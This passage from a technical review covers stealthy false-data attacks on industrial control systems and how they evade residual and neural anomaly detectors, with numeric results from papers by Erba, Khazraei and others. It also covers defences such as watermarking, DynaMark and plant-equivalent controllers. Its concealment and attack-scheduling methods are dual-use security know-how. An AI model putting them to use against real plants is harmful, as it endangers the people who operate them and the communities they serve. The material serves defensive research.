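3. At the first step where the ellipsoid overlaps the unsafe region, it calculates the overlapping share of the ellipsoid's volume. This is the feasibility of an attack.
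4. It multiplies the feasibility by the proximity, 1/(1 + number of steps until the overlap).

For the gravity-drained tank, the ellipsoid is an interval extending 215 mm on either side of the estimated level. At an estimate of 1,000 mm, the true level could be at most 1,215 mm, which is below the rim at 1,300 mm, so the score is zero. At an estimate of 1,150 mm, the interval runs from 935 to 1,365 mm and 15% of it lies above the rim, so the score is 0.15. If the same overlap first appeared five samples ahead, the score would be 0.025.

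Azzam and colleagues compare a high score to a failed login attempt, which is suspicious but doesn't prove an attack. They propose a low threshold for collecting more data and a high one for measures that prevent an accident. Early collection matters because an overflow or fire can destroy the records stored in a plant's controllers. In their simulations of the Tennessee Eastman process, warnings came well before a stealthy attack could cause damage. The main drawback is the work of setting up the system for each plant.

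The method needs a plant that settles without control, because otherwise the ellipsoid is unbounded. For the tank with a pump, the owner can instead use an interval that starts from the last manual measurement and grows by 2.1 mm per sample. The interval reaches the rim after 24 minutes, and measuring the level by hand resets it. With CUSUM, the owner would have to measure about every 70 minutes. That is still a lot of work, so a trusted level sensor would probably be cheaper.

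A controller that has learned to save energy by running close to a limit could keep such a warning on permanently. The owner can prevent this by using the calculation to constrain the policy. In the gravity-drained tank, a stealthy attack can't raise the level to the rim as long as the estimated level stays below 1,085 mm, so the owner can cap the target level there and let the policy choose any target below it.

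## What an attacker must learn, and how a plant can keep it hidden

An attacker without the process model has to learn how the plant behaves before any false reading can pass for a real one. The owner can make this harder by keeping some sensors out of reach, limiting how long the attacker can observe the plant, or keeping the model secret. Experiments with attackers who had only part of this access or knowledge give some idea of how much each obstacle hinders them.

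### Hiding from a learned detector

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tests a detector built on a neural network that has learned to reproduce a water system's normal readings. The detector raises an alarm when the network's average squared error across all signals exceeds a threshold. The tests use a simulated water network called BATADAL, with 43 signals recorded every 15 minutes, and the WADI testbed, with 82 signals recorded every second. In both, an attack has already disturbed the process, and the attacker tries to hide the disturbance by altering the readings sent to the detector.

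The table gives the share of attack samples that the detector still flagged. "One controller" means the attacker could alter only the signals that pass through a single controller.

| What the attacker knew and could alter | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replay of old readings, all signals | 0% | 7% |
| Replay, one controller | 36% | 64% |
| Full knowledge of the detector, all signals | 14% | 7% |
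| Full knowledge of the detector, one controller | 34% | 12% |
| No knowledge of the detector, all signals | 14% | 31% |
| No knowledge, one controller, could read all signals | 34% | 36% |
| No knowledge, one controller, could read only its signals | 39% | 45% |

The two systems differed in which obstacle mattered more. On BATADAL, keeping the detector secret made no difference, while restricting the attacker to one controller raised the flagged share by 20 percentage points. On WADI, secrecy raised it by 24 points and the restriction by only 5. Limiting what the attacker could read added another 5 to 9 points. None of these obstacles brought detection back to its original level.

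Altering only four well-chosen signals out of 82 reduced the share that WADI's detector flagged from 68% to 12%. Averaging the error over all signals probably contributed to this, because an attacker who corrects the few worst errors can bring the average below the threshold.

Secrecy about the type of neural network also gave little protection. On BATADAL, false readings prepared without knowledge of the detector worked against two other network designs. This makes sense because any detector trained on the same plant has to learn the same physical relations, and an attacker can learn them from the same readings.

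Replaying only some of the signals can make an attack easier or harder to detect, so an owner can't rely on a partial replay being detected. On BATADAL, Erba and colleagues found that replaying fewer than 40 hand-picked signals made the attack easier to detect, but replaying one controller's signals made it harder. These results only partly support their conclusion that replayed readings contradict the real ones and make an attack easier to detect unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the signals.

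Giving each sensor its own test removes the weakness of averaging. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) predicts every sensor's reading from the others and sets a separate threshold for each. Changing one reading can then make a different, correct sensor look wrong. The paper assumes an attacker who knows everything but can alter only a limited number of sensors. It proves that finding the most damaging hidden attack is NP-hard, but its approximate search still found very effective attacks.

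Their defence redistributes the false alarms by lowering the threshold on the sensors where a hidden attack would do the most harm and raising it where an attack would do the least. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the harm without appreciably increasing the total number of false alarms. An owner can do the same with any residual test once someone has calculated how much harm an attack on each sensor could cause.

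### How long an attacker has to watch

Erba and colleagues also limited how much normal data the attacker saw. On BATADAL, a quarter of the year's recording was about as useful to the attacker as all of it. When the attacker had only 5%, or 18 days, the detector flagged 22% of attack samples instead of 14%, so most still went undetected.

The WADI result for 5% of the data, about 16 hours, is uncertain because the paper gives two figures. The main text reports that the detector flagged 24% of attack samples, but the appendix reports 50%. The appendix also states that the attack improved with less data, which fits only the lower figure.

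A live run on the WADI testbed suggests that 15 hours of normal operating data may be enough for an attacker who controls every signal to hide a disturbance from the detector. Erba and colleagues recorded those hours and then disturbed the process in five ways. The detector caught four of the five disturbances without concealment and none with it. The disturbances lasted between 1 and 22 minutes, and five cases are too few for a reliable rate. But the run used physical equipment in real time, so it is the strongest practical evidence among these experiments.

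An attacker can probably learn a plant's behaviour faster if the plant repeats its normal conditions often. A small testbed goes through most of them in a day, while a town's water network may need a summer and a winter. An owner can't rely on a slow cycle for protection, because an attacker who copies the plant's data archive gets years of observations at once.

*Model-Free Budgeted Attack Scheduling for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2026 letter by ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, examines whether an attacker without the process model can pick the most damaging moments to alter sensor readings. The attacker has seen only normal readings and can alter only a fixed share of later ones. The letter compares this attacker with one who has the exact plant equations and noise covariance but assumes Gaussian noise.

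The attacker without the model kept to the planned share of altered readings within 1 to 2%, both in two synthetic systems and on recorded data from a heavy truck. The attacker with the model missed it by up to 8.96% when the noise had heavy tails. In one case, this reduced the damage to 1.37 times the normal level instead of the intended 1.84 times. Keeping the equations secret therefore protects little against this kind of attack, because an attacker can learn from recorded readings how often large residuals occur.

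The possible harm is also small, at least for the example tank. Even if the factor of 1.84 applied to the whole error in the estimated level, the error's standard deviation would rise from 1.4 to about 2.6 mm, which is less than 1% of the margin. An error of that size could still matter to a policy with a very high local gain.

The claim that these attacks escape every test on the residual is too strong. The proof relies on the Kalman filter's own prediction, which an attacker without the model has to replace with a learned one. The proof also covers the residual only at the altered sample. A false reading shifts the state estimate, so the correct readings that follow should produce larger residuals than usual, which a stateful test could detect.

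### Practising on a copy of the plant

An attacker may learn enough to hide a disturbance just by watching a plant, but needs more than that to steer the plant to a chosen unsafe state. Khazraei, Hallyburton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained neural networks to produce false readings that a chi-squared test on an extended Kalman filter would miss. Their attacker doesn't have the plant's equations as such, but can run a copy of the filter and test false readings on a copy of the system.

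The attacker knows more than this suggests, because anyone with a working copy of the filter effectively has the process model. The experiments actually vary how much practice the attacker gets and what the attacker can read during the attack.

In the first experiment, a controller balanced a simulated pendulum, and the attacker controlled both of its sensors. The detection test raised a false alarm in 1% of samples, and an attack counted as successful if it reached the given error without raising that rate. The attacks never succeeded when the attacker had trained on 50 time steps, but after 170 steps they made the pendulum fall in all 100 trials.

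Attackers needed more practice when the state estimate was kept secret. The table gives the share of attacks that pushed the pendulum 90 degrees from upright.

| Simulated practice runs | Attacker could read the state estimate | Attacker could not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% |
| 250 | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who couldn't read the estimate needed more than ten times as many runs. The extra runs would be a serious obstacle on a real pendulum, but simulated runs take almost no effort.

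The accuracy of the attacker's model mattered more than the practice. Khazraei and colleagues also tried an attack based on a linear approximation of the pendulum, which is accurate only near the upright position. This attack reached 22.5 degrees in every trial, but 45 degrees in only 14% of trials and 60 degrees in none, because the test detected the growing mismatch. A strongly nonlinear plant may therefore be safer from attackers who have only a rough model of it.

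In the second test, the attacker altered a simulated car's readings of heading and sideways position, but not its position along the road. With enough practice, the attacker pushed the car 14 metres from the centre of its lane in 82 to 99% of trials. The untouched sensor was of little use because it doesn't respond to sideways drift. In a more realistic driving simulator, false satellite positions alone caused collisions, even on routes the attacker had not practised.

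The obvious place for an attacker to practise against a learned controller is the simulator that trained the policy. It often contains a copy of the policy and a model of the sensor noise, as well as the process model. The plant's owner should protect the simulator, including any copies the policy's supplier keeps, as carefully as the control network.

### Which obstacle costs the attacker most

The experiments measured different kinds of success, so their numbers don't form a single ranking.

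| Experiment | Knowledge | Sensors controlled | Data or practice | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erba and colleagues, recorded data | normal readings only | one controller's | 14 days to a year | detection fell by about a third | simulated network and testbed recordings |
| Erba and colleagues, live run | with and without the detector's details | all | 15 hours recorded | all disturbances hidden | physical testbed |
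| Khazraei and colleagues (2021) | a working copy of the filter | both, or two of three | practice on a simulated copy | pendulum fell, car left its lane | simulation only |
| ud din and colleagues | normal readings only | the measured channel | a recording of normal operation | planned damage of 1.84 times normal | synthetic systems and truck recordings |

Keeping the right sensors out of an attacker's reach is still the best protection, though the evidence for this comes mostly from theory rather than these experiments. A trusted sensor that responds to the dangerous quantity limits the error that even an attacker who knows everything can cause. Keeping the model secret gives no such guarantee, because the attacker may eventually learn or steal it. But secrecy can force the attacker to practise on a poor copy, and on WADI, keeping the detector secret protected the plant better than limiting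 the attacker's access to one controller.

Limiting how long an attacker can observe the plant looks like the weakest defence. Hours or days of data were often enough to hide an attack, although none of these experiments used so little data to put a real plant in danger. The live run on WADI measured only whether the detector flagged the attack, and all the physical harm in the other experiments was simulated.

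### Watermarking the commands

Watermarking is the usual name for the secret test signal that can expose a replay attack. The owner adds a small random signal φ(k) to each command and looks for its effect in the readings:

command sent = u(k) + φ(k)

The check includes φ(k) in its prediction, so with true readings the watermark cancels out of the residual and the number of false alarms stays the same. Replayed readings contain the effect of an old watermark instead of the present one, so the residual grows. The chi-squared test can detect this without a change to its formula or threshold.

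For the example tank, the watermark could be a random change in pump speed at every sample. The process model has to use the commanded speed rather than the outflow meter's readings, because an attacker could replay those too. The residual then has a standard deviation of 4.5 mm in normal operation. The times below assume a threshold of 3 standard deviations and leave out the policy's own response.

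| Standard deviation of the watermark | Extra movement of the level per sample | Residual during a replay | Average time to an alarm during a replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4.5 mm | about an hour, the same as for false alarms |
| 2 points of pump speed | 1 mm | 4.8 mm | 36 minutes |
| 5 points | 2.5 mm | 6.0 mm | 7 minutes |
| 10 points | 5 mm | 9.1 mm | 75 seconds |

A watermark that hardly disturbs the tank takes more than half an hour to expose a replay. A watermark strong enough to expose one in 75 seconds constantly moves the level and wears the pump. Even that would be too slow if the replay hid a closed outlet, because the closed outlet fills the margin in 60 seconds.

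The policy can amplify the disturbance a watermark causes. The steep policy from the earlier example changes the pump by 20 points per millimetre, so if a 2-point watermark caused a 1 mm movement, the policy would respond with a change ten times the size of the watermark. An owner who plans to use a watermark should include it in the simulator when training the policy.

Watermarking works only while the signal is secret. An attacker who can read the commands, or who knows the secret that generates the random numbers, can work out the watermark. With the process model, the attacker can then calculate how the level should respond and include that response in false readings, which pass the test. Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that an attacker who only shifts the true readings doesn't need to know the watermark.

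It therefore helps to generate the watermark and run the check in the same cabinet as the pump's drive, connected by direct wiring. An attacker on the plant network then can't read the final command, so the watermark still works against replay.

### DynaMark

A watermark of constant strength disturbs the plant even when there is no attack. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026) instead use reinforcement learning to adjust the strength. They developed the method for machine tools, whose controllers are often closed systems with nonlinear behaviour that changes over time.

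The system repeats a short cycle:

1. The detector computes the chi-squared statistic from the latest residual.
2. A Bayesian update turns the statistic into a belief, the estimated probability that a replay is under way.
3. A learned policy takes the readings and this belief and chooses the variance of the next watermark, up to a fixed maximum.
4. The controller adds a random signal with that variance to its command.

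During training, the policy's reward falls if the watermark disturbs the machine or uses energy, and rises if it helps detect a replay. The policy learns in a simulator fitted to records of normal operation. Aftabi and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the plant and with the maximum in place, the average squared size of the machine's deviations stays bounded.

They tested it on a digital emulator of a Siemens Sinumerik 828D machine controller, a simulated mass attached to a nonlinear spring and damper, and a physical stepper motor. They report faster detection and less loss of control performance than with the alternatives, including a constant watermark and an adaptive one without reinforcement learning. The motor test goes beyond simulation, but a motor responds much faster than a water tank or a chemical reactor, so its detection times wouldn't apply to those systems.

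The adaptive design is weak against rare, fast attacks because the watermark becomes stronger only after the weak version has raised some suspicion. The belief can rise before an alarm sounds, because it also uses residuals below the threshold, but a replay that does its damage in a minute is over before the policy has much evidence. The owner can set a minimum watermark strength based on how quickly the plant could become unsafe, but a higher minimum disturbs normal operation more.

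An attacker could also set off the detector on purpose to make the policy shake the machine. The watermark's maximum strength limits the harm, so the owner should test the plant by running it for hours with the watermark at that maximum.

### Plant-equivalent controllers

Watermarking is meant to reveal attacks, while changing which sensors the controller relies on can reduce the harm from attacks that go undetected. This change may not affect normal control.

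Suppose the tank's controller needs the rate at which the level is changing. It can calculate this by comparing successive level readings or by subtracting the outflow from the inflow. Without noise or false readings, both calculations give the same rate and lead to the same command. If an attacker falsifies only the level readings, the calculation from the flow meters is unaffected.

Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn this into a general method for linear plants and controllers. The controller must have an internal state ρ, a memory such as the running sum of past errors. The method replaces it with:

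new internal state = ρ + F × y

Here y is the list of readings, and F is a matrix the owner can choose. The process model predicts how y will change, so the owner can rewrite the controller to update the new state and still produce the original commands. F determines how much the rewritten controller depends on each sensor.

This works only if the controller can predict the relevant changes in y from the readings and commands alone. Let A₁₂ be the part of the process model that describes how unmeasured quantities affect the measured ones. The condition is F × A₁₂ = 0, and a useful F exists if:

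number of sensors − rank of A₁₂ > 0

The rank counts the independent ways in which unmeasured quantities affect the readings. If the condition fails, adding a sensor may satisfy it. A sensor on a related quantity can be enough, so the new sensor doesn't have to duplicate an existing one.

The rewritten controllers give identical commands only in a plant without noise, disturbances or attacks. Any of these makes the commands differ slightly, and the owner uses that difference to choose the F that gives the smallest bound on the states a stealthy attacker can reach. The calculation assumes the attacker knows the plant, the controller and the detector, so the benefit doesn't depend on keeping them secret.

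### Results on four connected tanks

Huisman and colleagues applied the method to a simulated process in which two pumps fill four connected tanks. The original controller uses only the levels of the two lower tanks (1 and 2), but the method also needed level sensors on the upper tanks (3 and 4). The table gives the sum of the squared half-widths of the ellipsoid that encloses every state the attacker could reach.

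| Level sensors under attack | Original controller | Best equivalent controller | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85,360 | 75,785 | 11% |
| 4 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1% |
| 1 and 4 | 85,365 | 75,793 | 11% |
| 2 and 4 | 561,965 | 477,978 | 15% |
| All four | 1,326,004 | 1,115,141 | 16% |

Because these are squared distances, a 16% reduction makes the region only about 8% narrower overall. The ellipsoid also includes the controller's internal state, so not every water level necessarily stays 8% closer to its target.

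Protecting one sensor had a far greater effect. The bound is 85,365 when the attacker controls sensors 1 and 4, but it falls to 1.28 if the owner puts sensor 1 out of reach, which makes the region more than 250 times narrower. The original controller doesn't use sensor 4, so an attack on that sensor alone barely matters. A plant owner can use the same calculation to decide which sensor to protect first, even without changing the controller.

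In a simulated attack on sensor 1, the new controller kept tanks 1 and 4 closer to their normal levels but let tanks 2 and 3 move slightly further from theirs. An owner with one especially dangerous tank should therefore minimise how far that tank's level can deviate, rather than the size of the whole region.

### Whether this carries over to neural policies

The method rewrites a policy's internal state, so it can't be applied to a policy that maps each set of readings directly to an action and has no such state. It does work for a recurrent policy, which carries a memory from one sample to the next, if the plant is linear. The network subtracts F × y from the new state to recover its original memory, then computes the same action as before.

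Choosing a good F is harder. Huisman and colleagues can compute the best one efficiently because the plant and controller together form a linear system. With a neural policy, the combined system is usually nonlinear, so the owner would have to try different values of F in simulation and search for the worst stealthy attack on each. A limited search may miss that attack. The recovered memory would also contain any false reading, multiplied by F, and a policy with a high local gain could turn this into a large change in action.

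Any error in the linear process model also makes the rewritten policy act differently from the original, even without an attack. The owner would need to repeat the tests of normal performance instead of relying on the proof that the two policies are equivalent.

A simpler version is to train several policies that do the same job using different sensors. For the tank, one could rely mainly on the level sensor and another mainly on the flow meters, with a trusted level sensor to correct their drift. If both control the tank equally well, the owner can choose the one that a stealthy attacker affects least in simulation. The policies aren't guaranteed to behave identically, but this approach works for policies without memory and lets the owner favour the sensors that are hardest for an attacker to reach.
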